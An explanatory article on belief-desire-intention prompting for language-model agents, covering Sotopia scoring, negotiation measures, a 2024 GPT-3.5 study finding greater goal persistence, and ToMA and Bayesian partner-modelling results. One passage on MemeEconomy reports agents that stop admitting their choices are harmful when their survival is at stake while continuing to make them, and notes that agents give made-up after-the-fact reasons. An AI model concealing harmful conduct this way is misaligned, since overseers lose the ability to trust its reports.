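# Belief-desire-intention prompting for language-model agents and its effect on cooperation

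## Belief-desire-intention prompting and how cooperation is measured

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) prompting is a technique for steering a language-model agent, meaning a model that converses, bargains or plays a game in an assigned role. Before each message or action, the model must write down what the agent believes, desires and intends. These three categories come from the BDI model, an account of action that philosophers and computer scientists developed in the 1980s and 1990s.

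Much of the interest in the technique comes from the hope that agents that reason about mental states will behave more like people and handle conflicts of interest better. The evidence so far is mixed. A 2024 workshop study, *Investigating Goal-Aligned and Empathetic Social Reasoning Strategies for Human-Like Social Intelligence*, reported that BDI reasoning made agents more believable but also more persistent in their own goals, generally with some harm to their relationship with the other party. Other experiments, most of which prompt the agent to consider its partner, have found gains in cooperation, no gain, or a mixture of the two. The experiments differ in what the prompt makes the model write and in what the experimenters count as cooperation.

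### From a theory of planning to a prompt

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model began as a claim about people. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman argued that intentions are distinct from desires and beliefs. Some philosophers had reduced an intention to a combination of the two, so that intending to visit a friend is just wanting to go and expecting that one will. "We are planning creatures," Bratman wrote. People settle in advance what they are going to do, and their plans then guide their later choices in a way that desires do not. A person can reasonably want both to spend Saturday at home and to spend it with a friend in another city, but once she intends to make the trip, she buys a ticket and turns down other invitations. Bratman developed the idea in his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, where intentions are elements of partial plans, which help people organise their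 activities over time and with one another.

The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this philosophy into a logic, a formal language for stating what an agent believes, wants and intends at different moments. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe it as a temporal logic with possible-world semantics. Roughly, an agent believes something if it holds in every possible world that the agent has not ruled out. Logics of this kind are too expressive to run quickly, so Rao and Georgeff (1995) gave up some expressive power to build a practical interpreter. They also described an air-traffic management system, OASIS, which was then being tested at Sydney airport. According to Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, the practical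 model drew on an earlier program, the Procedural Reasoning System. The model stored beliefs only as simple facts about the current state of the world, with no "either-or" or "if-then" statements.

Agiollo and Omicini describe the cycle that software in this tradition runs through. Sensors deliver observations, and a belief revision function compares them with the agent's existing beliefs and updates those beliefs without introducing contradictions. An option-generation function then derives desires from the updated beliefs and current intentions. A filter discards desires that are unachievable given the agent's beliefs, and the rest become intentions. Unlike desires, intentions may not conflict with one another. For each intention, the agent selects a plan, usually from a library that a programmer wrote beforehand, and the plan determines its actions.

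A BDI prompt keeps the belief, desire and intention headings but leaves out the cycle. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, illustrate the difference with a user who tells a system that Google has a new chief executive. A classical knowledge-based system adds the statement to its store and can revise related beliefs to fit. A language model has no such store, so it can use the new fact while it remains in the prompt, but the knowledge in its trained weights does not change.

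The same holds for a belief or an intention that the model has written itself. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact notation for the procedure. Let H be everything in the agent's context: the scenario, its private goal and the conversation so far. A model without a template draws its next utterance u from the distribution P(u | H). A model with a mental-state template first draws a mental-state text m from P(m | H) and then draws the utterance from P(u | m, H). So m affects behaviour only as additional text in the context, which changes the probability of each possible utterance. No revision function compares the stated belief with what the other party said, and no filter tests whether the stated intention is achievable. The model can write that it intends to concede and then refuse to. The prompt also lacks the classical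 rules for when an agent should drop an intention, unless somebody writes them in.

### Whose mental state the model writes down

A belief-desire-intention prompt can ask the agent about its own beliefs, desires and intentions (own-state prompting) or ask it to infer the other party's (partner-state prompting). The choice matters a good deal for cooperation. Partner-state prompting draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from them.

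In an invented example, two campers, A and B, have to divide three packages of food and three of water. A needs food more than water, and B the reverse, but neither has told the other. B has just proposed that A take two food packages and one water, leaving B one food and two water. The table shows how A's reply differs under three prompts.

| Prompt | What A writes privately | What A then says to B |
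|---|---|---|
| No template | Nothing | "Thanks. Could I have the third food package as well?" |
| Own-state prompting | I believe B has offered me two food packages and one water. I want as much food as I can get. I intend to hold out for all three food packages. | "I need all three food packages. Two won't be enough." |
| Partner-state prompting | B probably believes that I need some of each. B kept most of the water, so B seems to want water more than food. B probably intends to settle soon. | "You seem to need the water most. Take all three and leave me the food." |

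All three replies are requests for all the food, but only the last includes an offer in return, and that offer is based on a line about what B seems to want. A real model may not follow this pattern. Under the own-state template, it might write that it wants a deal B can accept, and with no template, it might still note which packages B kept. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers but has no mental-state categories to fill in, could produce either kind of private text, or only arithmetic.

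In published work, the labels "BDI" and "theory of mind" cover different mixtures of prompting about the agent's own states and its partner's. The 2024 workshop study lists "Belief-Desire-Intent" as one of three reasoning strategies and introduces its subject as theory of mind, although beliefs, desires and intentions can also be the agent's own. *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind* (2025) treats the three states as components of theory of mind. Hwang and colleagues also use the term "theory of mind", but their prompt calls for one short paragraph that mixes the agent's own states with inferences about the partner "in roughly equal proportion". Their suggested contents also include emotions and gaps in knowledge, and the paragraph need only touch on any three of the items listed.

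*ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) most clearly separates using one's own mental states from inferring someone else's, because it gives each task to a different agent in a conversation. One agent speaks from its own set of beliefs, desires and intentions. The other infers up to three candidate sets for its counterpart, assigns each a confidence level, and speaks on the basis of the most likely one. In the fuller version, it also predicts the counterpart's next line and revises its guesses when the actual line differs. Yet Yang and colleagues define theory of mind broadly enough to include keeping track of one's own mental states, so both agents count as exercising it. The name of a method is therefore a poor guide to what it tests, since a result for "theory of mind" can come from an agent that wrote mostly about itself.

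### Conversations with a score: Sotopia

Several of the experiments take place in Sotopia, a simulated environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues built to test social skill in conversation (*SOTOPIA*, 2023). *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) uses Sotopia's data for work on negotiating agents.

An episode in Sotopia puts two characters into a scenario. Both know the setting, for example that one is selling an antique chair for $100 on his patio and the other is interested in it. Each also has a social goal that the other cannot see, such as buying the chair for $80 or selling it for $90. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything in each other's profiles except secrets, while strangers see nothing. The characters take turns, and on each turn an agent may speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing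 or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues wrote 90 scenarios with help from GPT-4, checked them by hand, and cast five pairs of characters in each, for a total of 450 tasks.

The degree to which the goals conflict varies widely between scenarios. In one, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common, so their interests coincide. In another, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, and one's goal is to share it while the other's is to keep it. An agent in the second scenario may show goal persistence, meaning that it keeps pressing its own goal when the other party resists or offers a middle course, or it may compromise, giving up part of its goal to make an agreement possible.

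After the episode a judge scores each agent separately on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its social goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important |
| Secret | -10 to 0 | Whether it kept what it had reason to hide |
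| Relationship | -5 to 5 | Whether the conversation helped or harmed the relationship |
| Social rules | -10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | -5 to 5 | What it gained or lost economically |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven dimension scores. Because two of the scales have a maximum of 0 and two more have a maximum of 5, the highest possible average is 40/7, or about 5.7, and the lowest is about -4.3. The published scores of GPT-4, the best of the four models in the original test, average roughly 3.3. An agent that gains a point on its goal and loses a point on the relationship keeps the same overall score, so a study of cooperation has to report the two separately. Hwang and colleagues report only relationship, knowledge and goal, so their average should not be compared with a seven-dimension score.

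The judge is usually another language model, which was GPT-4 in the original work. To check its reliability, Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers rate 200 episodes on the same scales. For characters played by models, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score was 0.71 on goal completion, 0.62 on financial benefits and 0.56 on relationship. It fell to 0.45 on believability, 0.33 on both knowledge and social rules, and 0.22 on secrets. Squaring these correlations shows that GPT-4's scores account for about half of the variation in human ratings for goals, a little under a third for relationships and a fifth for believability. The human ratings are also an imperfect benchmark, since the raters agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.503, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

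When GPT-4 and the raters disagreed, GPT-4 more often scored too high. This bias would cancel out in a comparison between two prompts if it were uniform, but not if it depended on the manner of speaking, which a mental-state template may well change. Later studies have also changed the judge. Hwang and colleagues use GPT-5-mini and report that its scores varied little over three runs, with average standard deviations of 0.04 for relationship and 0.13 for goal. This is evidence that the scores are consistent, but they may still differ systematically from how people would judge the conversation.

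A player can hold firmly to a goal and still get a high relationship score. On the 20 tasks that GPT-4 found hardest, Zhou and colleagues had people play against GPT-4 and against each other. When the two sides had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to offer a compromise in which each listened to a few chosen songs, whereas people tended to stick to what they wanted. When haggling with a target of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened at $454, so any further bargaining pushed the price above its target; people opened at $400. People playing against people scored 6.15 on goals, while GPT-4 playing against people scored 4.85. Their relationship scores were similar, at 0.80 and 0.70 respectively. More human-like behaviour may therefore include more persistence, which did no visible harm to the relationship in these games.

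The choice of partner also affects what a score measures. In self-play, both parties are the same kind of agent, and experimenters commonly report the average of their two goal scores, so a rise means that the pair as a whole did better. With a fixed partner, the tested agent can raise its own score by lowering its partner's. Its score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that a weak model worsened the performance of whichever model it talked to. In one case, a model kept ignoring GPT-4's questions about mutual friends, and both failed the task.

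### Fallback, agreement rate and joint gain

When each item in a negotiation has a fixed value, experimenters can score the outcome by adding up points instead of using a judge. They then use three measures. A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement, and it should refuse any deal worth less to it than its fallback. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Joint gain is the total value of an outcome to all parties, however it is divided.

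The two campers, with invented values, show how these measures can give different results. Camper A values each food package at 5 points and each water package at 3, and camper B values each food package at 3 and each water package at 5. Each has a fallback of 6 points.

| Outcome | A's points | B's points | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes all the food, B all the water | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A takes two food and one water, B the rest | 13 | 13 | 26 |
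| A demands all the food and two water; B refuses | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Both parties do worse under the near-even split in the second row than under the trade in the first, even though the split looks like the natural compromise. Each food package that goes to B instead of A reduces the joint gain by 2 points, and so does each water package that goes to A instead of B. If they divide things nearly evenly but give two water packages to A and two food packages to B, each ends up with 11. An even split is safe and friendly, but it reduces the joint gain whenever the parties have different priorities.

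In the third row, A demands too much. It would get 21 points and leave B with a single water package, worth 5. B is right to refuse because its fallback is worth 6, and both agents end up with 6. If B accepted, the agreement rate would rise but B would be worse off, so a high agreement rate is a good sign only if the deals are worth more to the agents than their fallbacks.

Pressing hard sometimes works. Suppose A demands all the food and just one water package. If B accepts, A gets 18 points, 3 more than from the best trade, and B gets 10, which is 5 fewer but still well above its fallback. The joint gain is 28. But suppose B, out of stubbornness or resentment, walks away from this demand in three negotiations out of ten. A then averages 14.4 points, slightly less than the 15 it could have had by trading, and B averages 8.8. A would break even if B accepted three times in four. The average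 joint gain is 23.2 over all ten negotiations, but still 28 over the seven that ended in a deal. Reporting only the value of completed deals therefore makes a stubborn agent look better than it is.

Sotopia has a few scenarios of this arithmetical kind. In one, which Hwang and colleagues reproduce, two roommates divide three books, two hats and a ball after a garage sale. The first values each book at 3 points and each hat at 2, the second values each book at 2 and each hat at 3, and both value the ball at 1. Their combined total is highest, at 16 points, when the first roommate gets the books and the second gets the hats. Each roommate's stated goal, however, is only to maximise their own points, and the description gives no fallback if they fail to agree, so the judge has to decide how many marks out of ten a share of 9 points deserves.

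## The 2024 Sotopia experiment in which agents pressed their own goals harder

*Investigating Goal-Aligned and Empathetic Social Reasoning Strategies for Human-Like Social Intelligence*, a paper from a 2024 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives the clearest report that BDI prompting makes an agent more insistent. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, three reasoning strategies, alone and in every combination, and compared the resulting agents in Sotopia's scenarios. The published abstract gives the direction of each result but omits the scores, the number of episodes and the wording of the prompts.

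### Three strategies, eight conditions

The strategies are Belief-Desire-Intent (BDI), Emotional Modeling and Processing (EMP) and Multiple Response Optimization (MRO), and their names suggest what each asks for. In Sotopia's scenario of two friends camping with a single blanket, an agent might play the one who wants to keep it. Under BDI, the agent might write that it believes its friend is about to ask for the blanket, that it wants to stay warm and that it intends to keep the blanket. Under EMP, it would work out what both campers are feeling, perhaps that the friend is cold and a little hurt, and reply accordingly. Under MRO, it would draft several replies, such as a flat refusal, an offer to take turns and an offer of a spare jacket, and then pick the best one. An agent that picks the draft most likely to secure the blanket will behave quite differently from one that also considers the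 friendship.

BDI templates vary just as much in their details. *MemeEconomy* (2026), a simulation in which agents choose memes to post in online communities and earn points called karma, uses a fairly demanding one. In every round, the agent fills in three fields. Under belief, it describes its understanding of an event, the people or things involved and any harm in the candidate memes. Under desire, it ranks its priorities, so it must choose explicitly between ethical rules and karma. Under intention, it commits to one meme and one place to post it. A template with only the question "What do you want?" would not require a ranking, so an agent could answer that it wanted both the blanket and a happy friend.

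Templates also differ in how often the agent fills them in. In the ToM-agent system, Yang and colleagues have the model generate several combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions for a character and pick one at random to start with. They found that the model tended to produce commonplace beliefs, so they fed its answers back and asked for opposite or counterfactual ones. After each round, the agent also judges whether its counterpart has understood its beliefs, desires and intentions, so even a prompt about the agent's own states can make it consider the other party.

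It is unclear whether the GPT-3.5-turbo agents in the 2024 experiment were prompted to describe mostly their own mental states or their partners'. The label "theory of mind" suggests that they had to infer their partners' states, but their stronger attachment to their own goals suggests that they wrote about themselves. The result is a reason for caution about own-state prompting if they mostly described themselves, but if they mostly described their partners, it counts against the method that most later researchers have used to improve cooperation.

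Three strategies that can each be on or off give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions: no strategy, each strategy alone, each pair, and all three together. This factorial design can show whether a strategy's effect depends on which others are used with it.

### What changed, and which agents did best

All the strategies raised believability, which the researchers took as a sign of more human-like dialogue. The agents also pursued their own goals more persistently, most of all with BDI, and relationship scores generally fell. The abstract is somewhat unclear about whether scores fell with BDI in particular or with greater persistence under any strategy.

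A lower relationship score need not mean that the agents damaged the relationship, since only a score below zero indicates harm. If the score dropped from 2 to 1, the two characters would still have parted on better terms than they started, whereas an equal drop from 0.5 to -0.5 would mean that the conversation did harm. Zhou and colleagues also tell the judge to consider effects on social status and reputation, so an agent can lose points for looking bad as well as for upsetting its partner.

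EMP alone did best overall, followed by BDI with MRO and then all three together. The researchers comment that combining strategies balanced out the unwanted effects, although a single strategy ranked first. Both can be true if the balancing refers to persistence and relationships and the ranking is based on some overall score.

If the ranking covers all eight conditions on one measure, the other five must lie below the top three, which is enough to work out what happened in most cases when BDI was combined with another strategy.

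| Agent before adding BDI | Agent after adding BDI | Change in overall performance |
|---|---|---|
| No strategy | BDI | Unknown, since both rank below third |
| EMP | BDI + EMP | Worse |
| MRO | BDI + MRO | Better |
| EMP + MRO | BDI + EMP + MRO | Better |

BDI and MRO (choosing among several replies) each worsened the results of an agent that had only EMP (attending to emotions), but each improved the results of an agent that already had the other, with or without EMP. A possible reason is that choosing among drafts lets an agent discard the pushiest ones, which would matter more when a BDI prompt had produced them, but this is a guess and depends on how the agents chose.

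The ranking does not show how BDI alone compared with no strategy, which is the comparison most relevant to BDI prompting. BDI alone may have scored higher overall than the plain agent, even with a lower relationship score.

### How an average can hide a trade

Because Sotopia's overall score is a plain average, it can stay level or rise while the relationship score falls. The table below uses invented scores, and the four remaining dimensions total 4 points throughout.

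| Agent | Goal | Believability | Relationship | Other four, total | Sum | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 2.86 |
| BDI, goal up and relationship down | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 2.86 |
| BDI, believability also up | 7 | 8.5 | 1 | 4 | 20.5 | 2.93 |

The first two agents have the same overall score, though the second got more of what it wanted and left its partner less well disposed toward it. The third row is closer to the reported pattern, because believability rose under every strategy. Its overall score is higher, so a reader who looked only at that column would conclude that BDI had improved the agent's social behaviour in every respect.

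Weighting the dimensions equally is convenient but works poorly for some purposes. A company that sends an agent to haggle once with a stranger may care little about the relationship, while someone using an agent to settle a dispute with a neighbour will care a great deal about it. The dimensions also affect one another. *Sotopia-RL* (2025), a study of how to train social agents, notes that some remarks advance a goal directly while others help by maintaining rapport and keeping the conversation going. An agent that loses a point on the relationship may therefore achieve less of its goal later, especially if the two parties meet again, and a score for a single episode would not reflect that.

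Averaging over the two parties can also hide one agent's gain at the other's expense. Suppose two agents each score 6 on their goals without a BDI prompt. If only one gets the prompt and pushes harder, it might rise to 8 while its partner falls to 3, lowering the pair's average from 6 to 5.5. If both get the prompt, their greater persistence may lower both scores to 5. The 2024 abstract does not specify whether one agent or both used a given strategy, so it is unclear which of these situations the goal results describe.

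### Persistence is not yet a refusal to compromise

An agent can be more persistent without being less willing to compromise. Sotopia's antique-chair scenario illustrates the difference. Here are four ways a buyer with a target of $80 might behave towards a seller with a target of $90.

| What the buyer does | Keeps pressing after resistance? | Gives up part of its goal? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
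| Accepts $90 at once | No | Yes | Sale at $90 |
| Asks for $80 three times, then pays $85 | Yes | Yes | Sale at $85 |
| Asks for $80 three times, then leaves | Yes | No | No sale |
| Holds out for $80 but offers to take the chair away today | Yes | No | Sale at $80 |

The last three buyers are all persistent. One compromises, one leaves with nothing, and one finds something else to offer and gets the price it wanted. Their goal scores would range from very low to full marks, so the goal score cannot measure persistence. A high score might reflect stubbornness, ingenuity or a seller who gave in. The relationship score cannot measure persistence either, because a rude buyer who ends up paying $90 could lose more marks than a polite one who leaves.

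None of the seven Sotopia dimensions measures concessions. To establish that BDI agents refuse to compromise, a researcher would have to read the transcripts and record whether, after its partner objected or proposed a compromise, each agent repeated its demand, changed it, offered something in return or left. Agents with and without the prompt would also have to receive comparable offers, because an agent that never receives a reasonable offer cannot accept one. The 2024 abstract reports persistence without indicating whether the researchers inferred it from scores or from the conversations.

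The agent's private BDI text would not be enough either. *MemeEconomy* treats such text as a behavioural probe and compares it with what the agent chooses, because language models often make up reasons after the fact. For example, an agent may admit that its choices are harmful when it is under little pressure, then stop admitting this when its survival is at stake, even though it continues to make harmful choices. Similarly, an agent in a negotiation might write "I intend to keep the blanket" and then share it.

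Whether more persistence is a fault depends on how accommodating the agent was to begin with. *SocialEval* (2025), which has models work through hand-written social scripts in English and Chinese, found that models preferred positive social behaviour even when it led them to fail at their goals. In Sotopia's original games, people also held to their goals more firmly than GPT-4 did. A prompt that makes an overly accommodating agent more persistent may bring it closer to how people bargain, which would fit the rise in believability. The lower relationship scores are a reason not to call this a pure improvement, though they could be acceptable in a scenario where the plain agent had been conceding everything.

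### Limits, and the lack of a replication

The experiment tested only GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. Newer models may follow a template more skilfully, or may already do some of this reasoning without being told to. There is some evidence that prompting a model to reason this way can hurt its results even when training it to do so would help. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a small model with 4 billion parameters negotiated less valuable outcomes when its prompt told it to infer what its counterpart wanted, act, and anticipate the reaction. Training the model on worked examples of the same steps, taken from GPT-5.2, gave better results than ordinary training on examples. Before training, the model was already fairly good at working out what its counterpart preferred, and its biggest weakness was predicting what the counterpart would do next. GPT-3.5-turbo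 may have had similar trouble with the BDI template, which could partly explain its lower relationship scores. This is only a possibility, because the small model was given a different task and measured with different scores.

Believability was the only dimension that rose under every strategy, but it is also one of those on which the scores from Sotopia's usual judge, GPT-4, tracked human ratings less closely. The judge's instructions for believability include checking whether an agent confuses its own identity. A template that makes the agent restate who it is and what it wants before every line could well reduce this confusion, which would raise the score without making the dialogue more human in any other way.

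The missing number of episodes matters because scores for social conversations are noisy. Suppose that relationship scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across episodes, and that the BDI agents score half a point lower on average. With 50 independent episodes in each condition, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/50) = 0.4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 450 episodes, the standard error is about 0.13, and the same gap would be hard to dismiss. The ranking is even less reliable, because eight conditions make 28 pairs to compare, and some condition has to come first even if the strategies make no difference. Workshop papers also usually get lighter review than main conference papers, and they often present early results.

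There appears to be no published replication of the eight-condition design on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work in Sotopia changes both the method and the model. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions*, Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025) have the agent estimate the probabilities of its partner's hidden intentions and update them after each utterance. They describe their gains as consistent but preliminary. *Social World Models* (2025) reports improvements of up to 18% from agents that use a structured record of a social situation, including the mental states of those involved, to predict what will happen next. Both results favour reasoning about mental states, but neither tests whether an agent becomes more persistent when it writes down what it wants for itself. *MemeEconomy* uses a full BDI template with recent agents, but to compare their stated motives with their choices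 of memes, in a task that involves no bargaining.

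## Modelling the partner's mental state in Sotopia conversations

The strongest evidence that explicit mental-state reasoning helps an agent get along with others comes from Hwang and colleagues, whose agents wrote private notes about both characters before speaking. Both goal and relationship scores rose. By contrast, BDI reasoning in the 2024 experiment made agents more persistent, and relationship scores generally fell. Xia and colleagues found a smaller improvement with an agent that assigns probabilities to its partner's possible intentions. Both improvements depend heavily on who the partner is and whether the evaluation counts the partner's score.

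### What the prompt achieves on its own

Hwang and colleagues worked mainly with two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each model in a plain condition and in one where a prompt told it to write a private paragraph of five or six sentences about mental states before each move. Neither condition involved any training.

The models wrote more about their partner's mental states than their own, although the prompt calls for an equal mix. About 72% of the mental states the 3B model wrote, and 78% of those the 7B model wrote, were about the partner. The experiment was therefore closer to partner-state prompting than its instructions suggest.

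The main comparison used self-play, so either both characters wrote mental states or neither did. On Sotopia's hard set (14 of the 90 scenarios), with GPT-5-mini as judge, the prompt raised the 7B model's goal score from 5.26 to 5.86 and its relationship score from 0.58 to 2.17. The 3B model's goal score rose from 4.96 to 5.27 and its relationship score from 0.18 to 1.04. The knowledge score changed little, rising for one model and falling for the other.

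Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models as judges, and added a third agent, LLaMA3-8B. The prompt raised both the goal score and the relationship score in all 12 combinations of agent and judge. The size of the scores is much less certain. GPT-5-mini gave the plain 3B model a relationship score just above zero, while Gemini gave it -0.92, and the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. Three people also checked GPT-5-mini's written reasons for its scores in 25 conversations. By majority vote, they found the reasons valid in 84% of cases for goals and in all cases for relationships.

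It is less clear that the mental-state content caused the improvement. No condition let the model write private, free-form reasoning of similar length, so the improvement might come from thinking before speaking, whatever the thoughts are about.

### Training on mental states that worked

ToMAgent, or ToMA, is a model that Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned to write more useful mental states. The training uses look-ahead, which means simulating what would happen next before choosing what to do now:

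1. At some point in a conversation, a model generates candidate mental states and an utterance to go with each.
2. A simulation continues the conversation from each candidate.
3. A language model reads each continuation and scores from 0 to 10 how far the speaker achieved its goal.
4. The researchers keep the candidates that led to high scores and fine-tune the agent's model on them.

Fine-tuning trains the model on two tasks: writing the selected mental state m given the context H, which raises P(m | H), and producing the selected utterance u given both H and m, which raises P(u | m, H). Hwang and colleagues also trained versions on only one of the tasks, which makes it possible to separate the tasks' effects. The table gives the hard-set scores from GPT-5-mini.

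| Condition | 3B goal | 3B relationship | 3B knowledge | 7B goal | 7B relationship | 7B knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 4.96 | 0.18 | 4.20 | 5.26 | 0.58 | 4.21 |
| Prompted for mental states | 5.27 | 1.04 | 4.05 | 5.86 | 2.17 | 4.51 |
| Trained on utterances only | 5.23 | 1.22 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 1.36 | 4.43 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42 | 1.70 | 4.08 | 6.30 | 2.40 | 4.33 |
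| ToMA, trained on both | 5.88 | 1.90 | 4.22 | 6.32 | 2.33 | 4.78 |

For the 7B model, the prompt alone accounts for 0.60 of ToMA's goal gain of 1.06, and for 1.59 of its relationship gain of 1.75. The 3B model depended more on training, with the prompt accounting for a third of its goal gain and half of its relationship gain. A larger model seems better able to use a mental-state instruction without being trained to.

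The untrained 7B model with the prompt scored higher on goals, relationship and knowledge than the 7B model trained on good utterances without mental states. For the 3B model, the two methods scored about the same. This is fairly good evidence that writing out mental states helps in a way that imitating successful utterances does not.

The case for full ToMA training over the prompt is weaker for relationships than for goals. Averaged over all four judges, the prompted 7B model scores 5.53 on goals and 2.12 on relationship, while ToMA scores 6.00 and 1.94. Training may have slightly harmed relationships, although a difference of 0.18 is small given how much the judges disagree. A slight loss would not be surprising, since the selection step is based only on the goal.

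Results from *Sotopia-RL* suggest that ToMA might be able to select mental states for their effect on the relationship as well as the goal without lowering its goal scores. Agents in *Sotopia-RL* learn from rewards for individual utterances and write no private reasoning. On the hard set, an agent rewarded only for goal progress scored 7.21 on goals and 2.49 on relationship, while one rewarded only for building the relationship scored 7.24 and 3.61. Combining both rewards with one for knowledge raised the goal score to 7.81.

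### Compromise and its limits

Hwang and colleagues also gave Gemini the conversations in which an agent scored at least 7 on its goal, asked it for the main reasons for the success, and sorted the answers into 25 categories. They did the same for the failures, where an agent scored below 4. The plain 3B model succeeded largely through building rapport, making direct requests and repeating them. ToMA built about as much rapport, but its successes more often involved compromising, accommodating the other character and offering solutions. These strategies are nearly the opposite of the persistence that the 2024 experiment found with BDI.

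However, the comparison has a selection problem. Both models succeeded mainly in scenarios where the two goals were compatible, but ToMA also succeeded fairly often in negotiations, attempts at persuasion and conflicts, where compromise is most useful. Its successes could therefore include more compromise even if it was no more willing than the plain model to compromise when facing the same offer. As with the 2024 result, only a count of concessions could show whether it was more willing.

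The plain 3B model tended to fail because it did not start the discussion, take action or provide necessary information. ToMA, although trained to think about its partner, more often failed because it tried unsuccessfully to persuade the other character, ignored their preferences or put itself first. These selfish failures were much rarer in the 7B version, but failures through inaction were more common. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the larger model had become more sensitive to its partner's feelings.

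The ToMA paper sorts the 90 scenarios by hand into 36 of cooperation, 28 of negotiation, 13 of persuasion and 13 of conflict. ToMA did at least as well as the plain 3B model in roughly three quarters of the conversations of each type, and gained most in the conflicts. The paper defines a conflict as a scenario that compromise can hardly resolve, but some of its examples have an obvious middle course. Two roommates argue about noise, though the music lover's instructions suggest using headphones, and two prisoners can both escape with a fine if they both keep silent. The gains in conflicts may therefore partly reflect agents finding solutions already available in the scenarios.

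One sample conversation from Hwang and colleagues shows how a friendly compromise can leave the main disagreement unresolved. A playwright wants a fair price for the rights to her play, and her friend, who owns a production company, has a limited budget. With the plain agents, she asks for $50,000, he offers $40,000, she suggests $45,000, and they part without a deal. The ToMA agents quickly agree to begin with a few community showings and remain enthusiastic to the end. Hwang and colleagues rightly present this as the more collaborative conversation, but the agents avoid the disagreement about money. The playwright promises her work without selling it, and nobody mentions a price for the rights. Her private notes before her last line include the aim of securing a fair price, but she then talks about how excited she is.

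### Putting probabilities on the partner's intentions

A prompted paragraph usually settles on one reading of the partner. Xia and colleagues instead keep several in play. Before the conversation starts, a model reads the scenario, the characters' backgrounds and the agent's own goal, then lists three to five intentions that the partner might have, each with a starting probability. After each remark from the partner, a model estimates how likely that remark would be under each intention. The new probabilities follow from Bayes' rule:

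B_new(θ) = P(o | θ) × B_old(θ) / Σ P(o | θ′) × B_old(θ′)

Here θ is a possible intention, o is the partner's latest remark, and B(θ) is the probability the agent assigns to θ. The sum runs over all the listed intentions and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In an example based on Sotopia's antique chair negotiation, with invented numbers, the buyer considers three intentions that the seller might have. The seller then says, "I could do $85 if you take it today."

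| Seller's possible intention | Probability before | Likelihood of the remark | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the highest price | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Clear the patio quickly | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Find the chair a good home | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.30, so dividing each by 0.30 gives the last column. The buyer now thinks it most likely that the seller is in a hurry, and could offer to collect the chair at once in return for a lower price.

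The agent also calculates its confidence, C = 1 − S / log k, where k is the number of intentions and S is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. C is 0 when all the intentions are equally likely and 1 when the agent is certain. In the chair example, C rises from 0.06 to 0.22, which is still low. The agent is supposed to ask questions when its confidence is low and act on the most likely intention when it is high. The system then adds the intentions and their probabilities to the prompt of the model that writes the agent's replies.

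The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are a language model's guesses. If the list of possible intentions omits the seller's real one, such as selling only to someone who will restore the chair, updating will never give it any probability.

Xia and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to generate the agent's dialogue and GPT-4o to play its partner. They compared the agent with a plain version and with one that received the partner's true intention at every turn.

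| Agent | Goal, all scenarios | Overall, all scenarios | Goal, hard set | Overall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.71 | 3.13 | 5.90 | about 3.02 |
| With estimated intentions | 7.32 | 3.45 | 5.93 | 3.14 |
| With the true intention | 7.62 | 3.38 | 6.14 | 3.03 |

The method's reported gains in overall score are 9.0% on all scenarios and 4.1% on the hard set, but the scores in the table imply a gain of 10.2% on all scenarios. The plain agent's overall score on the hard set, about 3.02, is inferred from the reported 4.1% gain.

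The goal score on the hard set barely changed. The overall score is the average of seven dimensions, so a rise of about 0.12 means the seven scores together rose by almost 0.9 points, of which only 0.03 came from the goal. Xia and colleagues do not report the other dimensions separately, but knowledge is a likely source of the increase, because an uncertain agent asks questions and learns from the answers. This would also explain why the agent that knew the partner's intention had higher goal scores but lower overall scores, since it had less left to find out.

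A difference of 0.03 is also too small to count as an improvement. *Sotopia-RL* reports two hard-set goal scores for its main agent with GPT-4o as both partner and judge, 7.17 and 7.39, which differ by 0.22. Even telling the plain agent its partner's true intention raised its hard-set goal score by only 0.24 points. If that helps so little, the bottleneck for this model is probably deciding what to do with the information.

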